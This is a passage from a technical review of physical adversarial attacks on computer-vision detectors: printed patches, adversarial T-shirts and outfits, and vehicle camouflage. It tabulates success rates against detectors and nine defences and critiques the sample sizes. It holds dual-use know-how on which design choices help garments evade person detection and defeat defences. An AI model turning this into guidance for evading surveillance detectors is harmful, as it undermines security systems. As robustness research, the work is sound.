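When visibility is 10 kilometres (the distance at which contrast falls to about 2%), skylight makes up only about 1.6% of the colour at 40 metres. In clear weather, the camera therefore probably causes more of the loss than the air. Its lens filter and sensor blur the image by a roughly fixed number of pixels, which matters more when the pattern is small in the image. A 2-pixel blur covers 1% of the width of a patch 200 pixels across, but 10% of the width of a patch 20 pixels across.

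Distance can also help an attack, since a small disturbance can cause a miss when the detector is already close to failing. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, projected patterns onto a model car 33 centimetres long. The median fall in the detector's confidence was 0.65% at half a metre, 15.91% at 1 metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a pattern.

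Distance thus weakens both the pattern and the detection, which may explain some of the spikes in Bagley and colleagues' curves. Results at one distance are also a poor guide to results at another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports its strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, for a printed patch 24 centimetres square on a person. That is closer than any position on the cut-out rig and much closer than most security cameras are to their subjects. With 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, a success rate near 50% has a random error of about ±22 percentage points.

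### Changing one condition at a time

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) changed one condition at a time in a real scene, then made the same change in software. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. Among these objects they placed one of their patches, designed to suppress every detection by YOLOv3. The table shows the results for this patch.

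| Change | Printed patch in the real scene | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting away from the camera | Effective up to about 40° | Effective up to about 40° |
| Turning in its own plane | Loses its effect beyond 20° | Loses its effect beyond 20° |
| Enlarging | Stronger effect | Stronger effect |
| Brightening the scene | Loses its effect when the image is overexposed | Almost no change |
| Changing the hue | Fails between about 200° and 300° on the colour wheel | Slight changes between 150° and 200° |

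Changes of angle and size followed the same pattern in the digital and physical tests, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Changes of light followed different patterns. Shifting the hue in software imitates a coloured lamp poorly, because the lamp also alters brightness, contrast and saturation. The brightness result also depends on the camera's exposure, which the team fixed so that bright scenes would be overexposed. Automatic exposure would partly compensate.

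The abstract reports a discrepancy of up to 64% in patch performance. This figure comes from one example under coloured light, not an average. Mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in its digital copy, a difference of about 65%. A small neural network trained on 23 photographs estimated the best colour settings for the copy. The digital tests of this patch also used the original file rather than a photograph of the print, so the gap probably includes losses from printing as well as the effect of lighting.

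A second patch is more like clothing because it had to overlap the object it was meant to hide. The table gives YOLOv5's average confidence for the picture of a person. The patch measured 7 by 7 centimetres unless another size is given.

| Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 |
| Patch facing the camera | 0.19 |
| Patch turned 60° to either side | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Patch turned 30° in its own plane | 0.50 to 0.52 |
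| Patch of 4 × 4 cm | 0.68 |
| Patch of 11 × 11 cm | 0.00 |
| Very dim light (4 lux) | 0.63 |
| Brightest light tested (61 lux) | 0.01 |

Patch size made the largest difference. A bigger patch also covers more of the picture, so the team repeated the size test with random noise. They accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial patch.

Bright light strengthened this patch, although it had weakened the other one. On the tennis racket, the effect reversed again, and confidence rose from zero at 6 lux to 0.75 at 50 lux. Schack and colleagues suggest that glare may have contributed and call for more tests. These results don't establish whether bright light generally helps or hinders an attack.

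The paper also reports that the second patch remained more effective when rotated in its own plane than when tilted. This holds for the cup and the bottle, but for the picture of a person, a 30° rotation in the plane weakened the patch's effect more than a 30° tilt.

The scores varied even when nothing moved. For the patch facing the camera, the standard deviation was 0.17, almost as large as the average of 0.19, so a single photograph could have made the attack look either very strong or fairly weak.

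### From pasted images to sweatshirts, 2019–2020

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) moved from digital images to clothing in stages and tried to find where the effect was lost. It tested detectors that were current at the time, so the rates it reports are now mainly of historical interest.

The first tests used COCO photographs with patches pasted onto the people in them. A patch trained against YOLOv2 reduced that detector's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. A plain grey patch reduced it to 48.0%, so covering part of the body accounted for about 16 of the 53 percentage points lost.

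The team then tested printed posters, taking 630 photographs at 15 places, with each poster at two distances and two heights. They counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. For every detector except YOLOv2, the team chose the confidence threshold with the best F1 score on a standard set of photographs, which makes comparisons between detectors fairer.

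The posters worked less well than the pasted patches. The team shows the success rates only in charts and reports the main digital results in average precision, so the gap between them cannot be calculated by simple subtraction. As a control, the team turned the best YOLOv2 patch upside down. It had the same colours and shapes but performed poorly, so the attack depended on the particular pattern and not just on covering the body with something colourful.

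Wu and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss:

- The camera changes the pattern through pixelation, processing and compression.
- Software leaves unnatural edges around a pasted patch, and these edges help a digital attack.
- A large print differs in colour and texture from the digital file.

To choose between them, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing 20 photographs and laying separately printed patches on top. The small prints matched the files very closely, but the attack succeeded only slightly more often on the dolls than on the posters. The team concluded that the camera was the main cause.

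The experiment is evidence against poor large-format printing as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that software-made edges helped the attack in the pasted images. A paper patch laid on a paper photograph has no such edges, so the dolls would have done worse in that case too. It would have been better to photograph printouts of the finished digital composites, with the edges included.

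The last stage tested clothing. One person wore eight printed designs at ten places, facing towards and away from the camera at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern had a success rate of about 50% on YOLOv2 and did not transfer well to other detectors. Each design appeared in only 40 photographs, so the random error is about ±15 percentage points even if the photographs are treated as independent. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. Patterns computed with simulated crumpling were less effective, which the team attributes to the harder computation.

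### What the printer and the camera change

Later studies more directly separated the effects of the printer from those of the camera. Biton and colleagues computed patches for five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one. Printing and photographing the patches shrank the drop in confidence by more than three quarters, from 0.31 to 0.07.

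The paper reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this count includes even the smallest changes. Between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78.26% of pixels also differed. The size of the largest change is more informative. On a scale of 0 to 255, it averaged 221 between the digital and printed patches and 75 between repeated photographs, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could produce a difference as large as 221.

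Biton and colleagues then used a projector to compute patterns directly on the object, as the camera saw them. With a single lens, YOLOv3's confidence for the stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and zero with the projected pattern. For the model car, it was 0.96 with the print and 0.16 with the projection. This supports the idea that printing and photography cause the loss, because the new procedure accounts for the camera's changes and uses no printer. The comparison is inexact, since a projector also lights the surroundings and the projected patterns changed the image about four times as much as the prints did.

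*DOEPatch* (2023) compared a patch before and after printing on a white cotton T-shirt. The photographed print was less smooth than the file, and the paper attributes a reduction in colour loss to a penalty for unprintable colours. Limiting the colours does not always weaken an attack. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then computed patterns for vehicle roofs using only colours the printer could reproduce. These patterns were stronger than ones using an ordinary digital palette against three of six models that label every pixel, and weaker against two of four detectors.

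Their physical test found no sign that the attack worked, but it could only establish that the success rate was probably below 13.3%, the upper limit that 21 independent trials with no successes would give at 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the result does not show that printing weakened the attack. A clothing trial of similar size would have the same problem.

The camera can affect an attack's success as much as the pattern does. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two conventional cameras and four phones. The table shows attack success rates on YOLOv5, based on 20 photographs for each combination of patch and camera.

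| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The paper's own patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

Each photograph changes the result by 5 percentage points, so small differences between cameras mean little. The gap between 0% and 35% for AdvPatch is harder to dismiss, and a team using only one of those two cameras would have reached a different conclusion.

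Across all six cameras, AdvPatch succeeded in 21 of 120 photographs (17.5%), close to its digital rate of 19.7%. T-SEA succeeded in only one, although its digital rate was 44.5%. The paper argues that image processing inside the camera weakens attacks. But in its digital test with four simulated processing settings, both patches and random noise had higher success rates than without processing. This kind of processing therefore does not explain T-SEA's low success rate in the photographs. Printing is one of the remaining possible causes.

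*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) isolated the effect of image processing by showing thousands of images on a monitor in front of a fixed camera. Patterns computed for one commercial image processor succeeded in 93.5% of cases on that processor, but in no more than about 60% on three other processing systems. An attack can therefore depend on one camera's processing even when the lens, sensor and scene stay the same. The success rates do not apply to clothes, because the patterns altered whole images.

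### What cardboard and screens leave out

Each setup includes only some of the changes between a digital file and a camera's view of a person in printed clothes:

| Setup | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and cardboard cut-out | Camera, distance, viewing angle | Printing, fabric, walking, body depth |
| Poster held by a person | Printing, camera, distance | Fabric, the fit of clothes, walking |
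| Paper doll | Printing, camera | Fabric, walking, body depth |

A screen emits light, so it stays bright in a dim room, while a shirt only reflects light and darkens with its surroundings. This difference may favour the attacker, as it did in Hingun and colleagues' sign simulations. Because Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen, they left out the usual penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Their rig can be used to compare patches fairly, but not to predict how a printed version would perform.

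A cardboard cut-out is also flat, so from 45° to the side it appears about 71% as wide, but no part of the pattern disappears from view as it would on a real body. Testing viewing angle with a cut-out therefore measures how well the pattern works when it looks narrower, which is an easier test than having a person turn.

Wu and colleagues found that FCOS was the easiest of their detectors to fool with posters but was quite robust against printed clothes. This may be because a patterned shirt looks more natural than a poster held in front of the chest, and more like the clothing in the detector's training photographs.

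## Trials with people wearing the clothes

Clothing on a moving person creases, turns out of view and gets hidden behind arms and bags. Tests on cardboard figures leave all of this out, so researchers have their best patterns made into garments and film people wearing them. Most of these trials involve two to five wearers.

### How a worn trial is run

Hu and colleagues set out a procedure in 2022 that several later teams have followed:

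1. A textile printer puts the pattern on polyester cloth, and a tailor makes T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it.
2. The wearer stands 2 metres from a camera fixed 1.38 metres above the ground and slowly turns a full circle.
3. The team takes 32 frames from the video, about one for every 11° of the turn.
4. Someone draws a box around the person in each frame by hand.
5. The detector processes the frames, and software counts those in which no predicted box matches the drawn one.

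Researchers have to draw the boxes around people by hand because a filmed frame has no version without the adversarial pattern from which software could copy them. The wearer has to change clothes for the control recording, so the pose and the light are never quite the same. Some teams instead put a second person in ordinary clothes in the same frame.

Some teams film the wearer turning a full circle, which gives every viewing direction equal weight. Others film people walking, which captures more natural movement, but a person walking towards the camera shows mainly the front of the clothes. A chest patch can therefore score well in a walking trial but poorly when the wearer turns.

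### The T-shirt trial of 2020

In the first large worn trial, Xu and colleagues recorded 24 test videos of two or three people walking side by side or at different distances, with one of them wearing the adversarial T-shirt. They recorded everything with an iPhone X. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper lists 928 frames from an elevator, a hallway, a street, and a fourth location that the team had not used when computing the pattern.

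The trial compared three designs printed on the same style of white shirt. One was the 2019 cardboard patch. The team computed the other two, one with a simulation of creasing cloth and one without. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Detector and design | Indoors | Outdoors | New people and places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, patch of 2019 | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| YOLOv2, without cloth simulation | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
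| YOLOv2, with cloth simulation | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN, patch of 2019 | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN, without cloth simulation | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN, with cloth simulation | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

The comparison between the designs is less dated than the rates themselves. With the same team, kind of shirt and rule for success, simulating the cloth added about 20 percentage points to the success rate on each detector. The shirt also worked with people and places that the team had not used to compute its pattern, at rates close to the average.

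Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rate outdoors to changing light and other variation, but the sample may be too small to support that. Three designs for two detectors make six shirts, and there were six videos in each place, with only one adversarial wearer per video. If the 24 videos cover all the designs, each shirt would have one video per place, and the outdoor rate of 47% would come from a single video of about 48 frames. Even if those frames were independent, the random error would be about ±14 percentage points, nearly the whole gap between indoors and outdoors.

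In smaller tests, the team filmed five new people, two women and three men, with two phones. The shirt worked well up to 20° from the front and up to 4 metres away. Its success rate fell sharply at 30°, where part of the pattern was out of view. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

Posture also affected the success rate. From straight ahead at 1 to 2 metres, the rate on YOLOv2 was 63% for running in place, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting, which hides much of the shirt. Busy surroundings lowered the rate less, with 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads. The overall 57% is an average, so it depends on which postures, angles and distances the team filmed, and more footage of seated people would have lowered it.

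### Covering the whole garment

The viewing angle changes as someone walks past a camera, so a shirt that fails at 30° is of little use. Hu and colleagues tested whether a texture covering the whole garment would solve this problem. They measured the success rate against YOLOv2 separately at each viewing angle, again averaging over nine confidence thresholds.

The texture scored close to 1 from the front and from behind, but lower from the sides, where less of the cloth is visible. The single patches of 2019 and 2020 worked from the front but became less effective as the wearer turned. Repeating those patches across the cloth made them work from more angles, but their score stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle.

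Distance was a bigger problem. The team repeated the whole procedure for the T-shirt at seven distances, with 192 frames at each. The score fell from 0.791 at 1.6 metres to 0.257 at 7 metres. The paper's main results were measured at 2 metres, near the favourable end of that range.

The often-quoted comparison of garments, 0.893 for the dress and 0.771 for the T-shirt, probably uses only the indoor half of the frames. The T-shirt scored 0.771 indoors, 0.714 outdoors and 0.743 overall. If the other garments were scored the same way, each figure comes from 96 indoor frames of three people.

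Shirts with textures computed on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 were less effective outdoors than indoors, but those with textures computed on Faster R-CNN and a related detector, Mask R-CNN, were slightly more effective outdoors.

Changing the detector had a much larger effect. The YOLOv2 shirt scored 0.000 on Faster R-CNN, so Faster R-CNN found the wearer in all 192 frames even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The Faster R-CNN shirt, however, still scored 0.617 on YOLOv2.

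The shirt computed on YOLOv3 scored 0.701 on video images that the team had halved in size before running the detector. YOLOv3 detects people of different sizes in separate branches. The pattern mainly affected the branch for medium-sized figures, and the people in the original videos were outside that range. A random texture still scored zero at the reduced size, so the shrinking did not hide people by itself. However, a camera operator has no reason to choose an image size that makes the shirt more effective.

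### Hands, distance and daylight

In *DePatch*, Cheng and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically. They compared their pattern with the 2022 texture on YOLOv2, using 108 frames of three people for each condition. The rates below are averages over a dress, a long-sleeved shirt and a short-sleeved shirt.

| Condition | Texture of 2022 | *DePatch* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 77.78% | 100% |
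| 3 metres | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 metres | 33.33% | 86.42% |
| One hand in front of the pattern | 77.08% | 100% |
| Both hands in front of the pattern | 54.63% | 85.50% |
| Full turn | 80.55% | 96.29% |
| Outdoors | 62.96% | 68.52% |
| Average | 69.47% | 90.96% |

The new pattern was 21 points better on average, but its lead varied widely by condition. It was 53 points at 4.5 metres, zero at 3 metres and less than 6 points outdoors. The average weights all seven conditions equally, and only one was outdoors. If half had been outdoors, the average lead would have been much smaller.

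Both patterns did at least as well at 3 metres as at 1.5 metres. The 2019 patch, printed as a poster and attached to a T-shirt, peaked more sharply, with 12.04% at 1.5 metres, 59.26% at 3 metres and zero at 4.5 metres.

Some of the reported success rates cannot come from 108 images. The *DePatch* poster with one hand in front of it has a rate of 95.83%, which would be 103.5 of 108 images. That rate matches 46 of 48 images, and several other rates for partly covered posters are also consistent with a total of 48. Those conditions probably had fewer images than the description of the trial suggests.

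Cheng and colleagues also write that their pattern sometimes makes the detector draw person boxes in the wrong place. These frames count as successes, so they may make up part of the 90.96%. The comparison has no control garment either, which matters most outdoors, where the new pattern's rate is lowest.

### One outfit against nine defences

These trials used detectors without defences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested clothing against defended detectors in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025). Most such defences were designed for patches, and the team suspected they would fail against a pattern covering most of the body.

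In a digital test on the INRIA photographs, a Faster R-CNN detector protected by the FNC defence kept an average precision above 53% against a patch of the usual size, compared with 37.30% for the unprotected detector. FNC made no significant difference when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and computed to counter the defence.

For the worn trial, the team had four outfits made, each a shirt and trousers. They computed one pattern on the undefended Faster R-CNN, one on a version with adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images), one on a version with FNC, and one on all three together. Two actors, aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 cm tall, turned full circles 4 metres from the camera. The team took evenly spaced frames from the videos and drew the boxes by hand. The confidence and IoU thresholds were both 0.5.

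The table gives the success rates of three of the outfits. The combined outfit is the one computed on all three versions of the detector.

| Defence | How it works | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for adversarial training | Combined outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on disturbed images | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
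| IDBD | Filters regions with dense detail and abrupt changes | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a specially trained frame around the image | 72.66% | 71.09% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Suppresses regions with abrupt changes | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | Finds regions with dense detail and paints over them | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals inside the network | 92.19% | 65.62% | 94.53% |
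| SAC | Finds patches with a trained model and removes them | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained model | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Caps unusually strong signals inside the network | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |

(The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the combined outfit on the undefended detector, apparently a misprint for 96.09%.)

Adversarial training cut the success rate of an outfit designed without regard to the defence from 96.09% to 5.47%, even though the detector had been trained on faint changes to individual pixels, not printed clothes. A trial with only that outfit would have supported the claim that adversarial training solves the problem. But the same detector missed the wearer in 64.84% of the images when tested against the combined outfit, which was designed with the defence in mind.

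The combined outfit performed as well against the undefended detector as the outfit made for that detector alone. Against the detector with adversarial training, it did worse than the outfit made for that detector, which reached 76.56%. That specialised outfit was much weaker elsewhere, with a rate of 46.88% against FNC, for example.

The team used only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC, to compute the combined pattern. Against the other seven, it still succeeded in at least 69.53% of the images. All nine defences protected the same detector, and the team tested a second one, FCOS, only in rendered images. The trial therefore does not show whether the outfit would hide anyone from a camera that uses a different detector.

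Each of the four outfits had the same success rate with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence. The simplest explanation is that neither method recognised the clothes as a patch, so the detector received practically unchanged images. A defence that looks for a bounded square on a person may find nothing to remove when the pattern covers the whole outfit.

The trial had no control garment, so it is unclear whether the first outfit, with its 5.47% rate, had any effect on the detector with adversarial training.

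### Side views and long distances

The average over a full turn combines good and bad angles, so an average of 65% can describe clothes that nearly always work from the front and often fail from the side. From the front, the combined outfit succeeded in more than 80% of the images against every defence. Most defences did best when the actor stood side-on. Zhang and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, explain that a side view shows less of the pattern.

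The team then had an actor walk towards and away from the camera, which recorded only the front and back. Against the undefended detector, the success rate stayed high and averaged 99.22%. With LGS or UDF, the rate dropped noticeably beyond about 6 metres. IDBD and Jedi, which detect dense detail, protected better at close range, where the camera could resolve more of the pattern.

Across all viewing angles, the attack's success rate fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but it always stayed above 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector with adversarial training is worse at finding small figures. If so, some of its misses at long range were not caused by the clothes, and filming the same walk in plain clothes would have shown how many.

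### What 128 images can show

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many images each percentage comes from, but it was probably 128. All 40 success rates in their comparison of outfits and defences are multiples of 1/128 (5.47% is 7 out of 128, 64.84% is 83 and 96.09% is 123). With two actors, that would be 64 frames each, or one for every 5.6° of a turn.

If the 128 images were independent, the uncertainty would be easy to calculate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives these 95% ranges:

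| Result | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First outfit, adversarial training | 7 of 128 | 3% to 11% |
| Combined outfit, adversarial training | 83 of 128 | 56% to 73% |
| Combined outfit, no defence | 123 of 128 | 91% to 98% |

But the images are no more independent than the frames of the earlier trials, because all 64 frames of one actor share a body, a way of standing and the fit of the clothes. Evenly spaced frames give a precise estimate of how often the detector missed these two actors during these turns. The estimate is less certain for other wearers.

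Survey statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would carry the same information:

$$n_\text{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of images, *m* the number per person, and *ρ* the correlation between the results of two images of the same person. Each image counts as an independent observation when *ρ* is 0, but when *ρ* is 1, all images of a person give the same result and together count as one observation.

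| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | 95% interval for 83 of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 56% to 73% |
| 0.05 | 31 | 47% to 79% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 34% to 87% |

The correlations are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues publish only the average of the two actors' results, and even a rough estimate of the true correlation would require each actor's results separately.

Separate results for the two actors would still not be enough for a useful confidence interval. If the detector missed one actor in 60% of the frames and the other in 70%, the average would be 65%, with a standard error of 5 points. With only two people, the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 12.7 standard errors, or ±64 points. With ten people and the same spread, it would be about ±5 points.

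Large differences between outfits are still informative despite these doubts. The detector with adversarial training missed the wearer of the first outfit in 7 images and the wearer of the combined outfit in 83. If each actor appears in 64 images, each was missed at least 19 times in the combined outfit, because the other can account for at most 64 of the 83 misses. The two actors together were missed only 7 times in the first outfit, so the combined outfit worked better for both of them.

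The order of the defences is far less certain. Against the combined outfit, adversarial training and IDBD differ by six images, and UDF and LGS differ by two. Adding a third actor could easily reverse the order within either pair.

### More wearers and more places

*DePatch* and the trial by Zhang and colleagues both used few people and many frames of each. *BadPatch* (2024) introduced a dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, with more people and fewer photographs of each. Twenty participants wore nine T-shirts with different adversarial patches in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The dataset contains about a thousand photographs, collected over six months. Boxes mark the people and the patches in each photograph, so researchers can also use the dataset to test methods that detect patches.

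With 50 photographs per person and a correlation of 0.2 between photographs of the same person, a thousand photographs would have an effective sample size of about 93, ten times that of 128 frames from two people. The dataset is less suited to comparing shirts fairly, because the team refined its method several times during the six months. Early and late shirts may therefore differ in quality as well as in the places and people photographed. The paper shows that the shirts often evade YOLOv5s, a small detector, and plots the results at different confidence thresholds.

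*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports the largest of these trials by number of images. Its clothing needs a pattern that shows up in both visible and thermal images. Five volunteers appeared in groups of two, three or four. They wore the adversarial clothing, clothing with a random pattern or ordinary clothes, or held a patch from an earlier study. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them simultaneously, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

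The team recorded 116 videos and took one pair of images per second, for a total of 5,220 pairs, an average of 45 per video. A person moves noticeably in a second, so these images are less alike than neighbouring video frames. The table gives the success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The first three detectors combine the two kinds of image at an early, middle or late stage of processing. The last two rows are for separate YOLOv11 detectors, one for each kind of image.

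| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Earlier patch | Adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Middle combination | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late combination | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

On average, the detectors missed people in adversarial clothing in 71.0% of cases and people in ordinary clothes in 14.2%. The conditional rate, which excludes people the detectors missed even in ordinary clothes, is about 66%. The average for the random pattern was also 14.2%, so an unusual garment made of the same materials had no effect by itself. The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues lack this random-pattern control.

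The earlier patch was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it works only within about 30° of the front, and the trial covered all viewing angles around the wearer. Its low average is weak evidence of how well it works when it faces the camera.

The study's table gives separate failure rates for the two YOLOv11 detectors, 61.2% and 64.4%, but not how often both failed on the same image pair. A system that runs both and accepts a detection from either one misses a person only if both fail at the same moment. Given the separate rates, that could happen in anywhere from 25.6% to 61.2% of the image pairs.

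Five people is still a small sample, even with thousands of images. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by the correlation between results from the same person, so at a correlation of 0.2 the limit for five people is 25. Varying the places and times of day makes the result less dependent on any one setting but does not make up for having so few wearers.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate above 80% for a garment whose pattern stays hidden until a built-in heater activates it, which takes up to 50 seconds. A team could use this kind of clothing to make a matched control recording by filming the same person before and after activation, with no change in the garment's cut or fit.

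### Sampling people instead of frames

A trial can produce better evidence from the same number of images if more people wear the clothes. Sixteen people with eight frames each give 128 images, as do two people with 64 frames each. If frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 53 with sixteen people and 9 with two. Both trials require labeling 128 images, so the extra cost is mostly in recruiting wearers and making clothes in several sizes.

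Trials should use wearers of different builds. In rendered tests, Zhang and colleagues found that a texture became less effective when it shifted slightly on the body, as it does when a garment is too loose or too tight. They adjusted their method to tolerate such shifts, but a trial with two actors, both at least 178 cm tall, is a poor test of whether the adjustment worked. Shorter and heavier people would show more or less of the pattern and stretch it differently.

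A hundred frames recorded outdoors in one afternoon contain little information about other weather. Recording on several days and at different hours would let a team measure how much the rate changes with the light.

Most of these trials also rely on one camera or one phone for each kind of image. In the comparison described earlier, the 2019 patch's success rate ranged from 0% to 35% across six cameras. Xu and colleagues used two phones for their smaller tests but published only the average. Two or three cameras side by side could film each turn at the same time, so the wearers would not have to repeat it.

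Ideally, every participant would wear every garment, including a plain one and one with a random pattern, at the same marks on the floor, with the order varied between participants. Researchers could then compare garments on the same person, which removes differences in height and build from the comparison. They could also publish the success rate for each wearer and garment, which for sixteen people and three garments would be a table of 48 numbers. Readers could use it to calculate the uncertainty themselves.

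## How well digital scores predict physical ones

Few teams could run a trial with sixteen wearers for every pattern they compute, so they print only the patterns with the best digital scores. This makes sense if those scores predict how well the printed patterns work in front of a camera. To check this, a study has to test the same patterns both digitally and physically. Hingun and colleagues' work on traffic signs did not do this, because it compared one simulation with another.

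Xu and colleagues tested three shirt designs digitally and physically on two detectors. In the digital test, software put the patterns on a shirt in ten videos of moving people, 534 frames in all. In the physical trial, people wore the printed shirts. The table gives attack success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Detector and design | Digital | Physical | Physical ÷ digital |
|---|---|---|---|
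| YOLOv2, patch of 2019 | 24% | 18% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv2, without cloth simulation | 48% | 37% | 0.77 |
| YOLOv2, with cloth simulation | 74% | 57% | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN, patch of 2019 | 22% | 14% | 0.64 |
| Faster R-CNN, without cloth simulation | 34% | 26% | 0.76 |
| Faster R-CNN, with cloth simulation | 61% | 47% | 0.77 |

Five of the six physical rates are about three quarters of the digital ones, and the designs rank in the same order on both detectors. Some of the loss may come from the locations, since the digital videos came from the same places as the footage used to compute the patterns, while the physical trial added a new street and another unfamiliar location. On YOLOv2, the best shirt lost 10 points indoors and 27 outdoors.

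In a supplement, Xu and colleagues varied one setting, which controls how strongly the computation favours smooth patterns over sharp detail. These are the results on YOLOv2:

| Weight on smoothness | Digital | Physical | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% | 31 |
| 3 | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| 5 | 69% | 55% | 14 |

The sharpest pattern had the best digital score but the worst physical one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a camera may not capture a sharp pattern well. Cutting each digital rate by a quarter would have predicted physical rates of about 62%, 56% and 52%, and would have wrongly ranked the sharpest pattern first.

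The supplement gives no frame counts for these three shirts. If each had about 155 frames, a sixth of the number in the main trial, the random error would be about ±8 points, so the order of the physical rates could be due to chance. The drop in the loss from 31 points to 14 is harder to attribute to chance. The team used the middle setting for its main results because it offered the best compromise between the two tests. The well-known 57% is therefore the best of three physical results and probably a little optimistic.

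Digital scores could be used to predict a pattern's physical success rate, to rank patterns correctly, or to show whether a change to a pattern helps or hurts. They predict the physical success rate much less well than results from the 2020 adversarial shirts suggest.

### Whether the percentage carries over

Other studies report losses much larger than a quarter between digital and physical tests, and also gains. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* compared its clothing with three alternatives in both digital and physical tests. The table gives average success rates over five detectors.

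| Clothing | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| Random pattern | 6.4% | 14.2% |
| Earlier patch | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial clothing | 99.6% | 71.0% |

The adversarial clothing scored 29 points lower in the physical trial than in the digital test, while the earlier patch seems to have become twice as effective. But the detectors also missed far more people in ordinary clothes in the physical trial. That trial included groups of people and scenes at nightfall, while the digital test showed one rendered person at a time, and this difference probably accounts for many of the extra misses.

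Subtracting the rate for ordinary clothes changes both results. The earlier patch added 13 points in each test, so it was no more effective physically than digitally. The adversarial clothing added 99 points digitally and 57 physically, a loss of 42 points. The loss was only 29 points before the subtraction because the physical rate included more misses that the pattern did not cause.

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop for a car. They tested a camouflage texture in simulation, then on a small model car, and then on a real Peugeot 307 wrapped in printed film. They took 394 photographs of the real car, with and without the film, from the ground and from a rooftop. The table shows the share of cases in which each detector missed the car, first plain and then camouflaged.

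| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR (transformer) | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

Excluding cases in which the detector would have missed the plain car, the camouflage hid the car from YOLOv5 in about 43% of the simulated images and 14% of the photographs. For RT-DETR, the figures were 58% and 2.5%.

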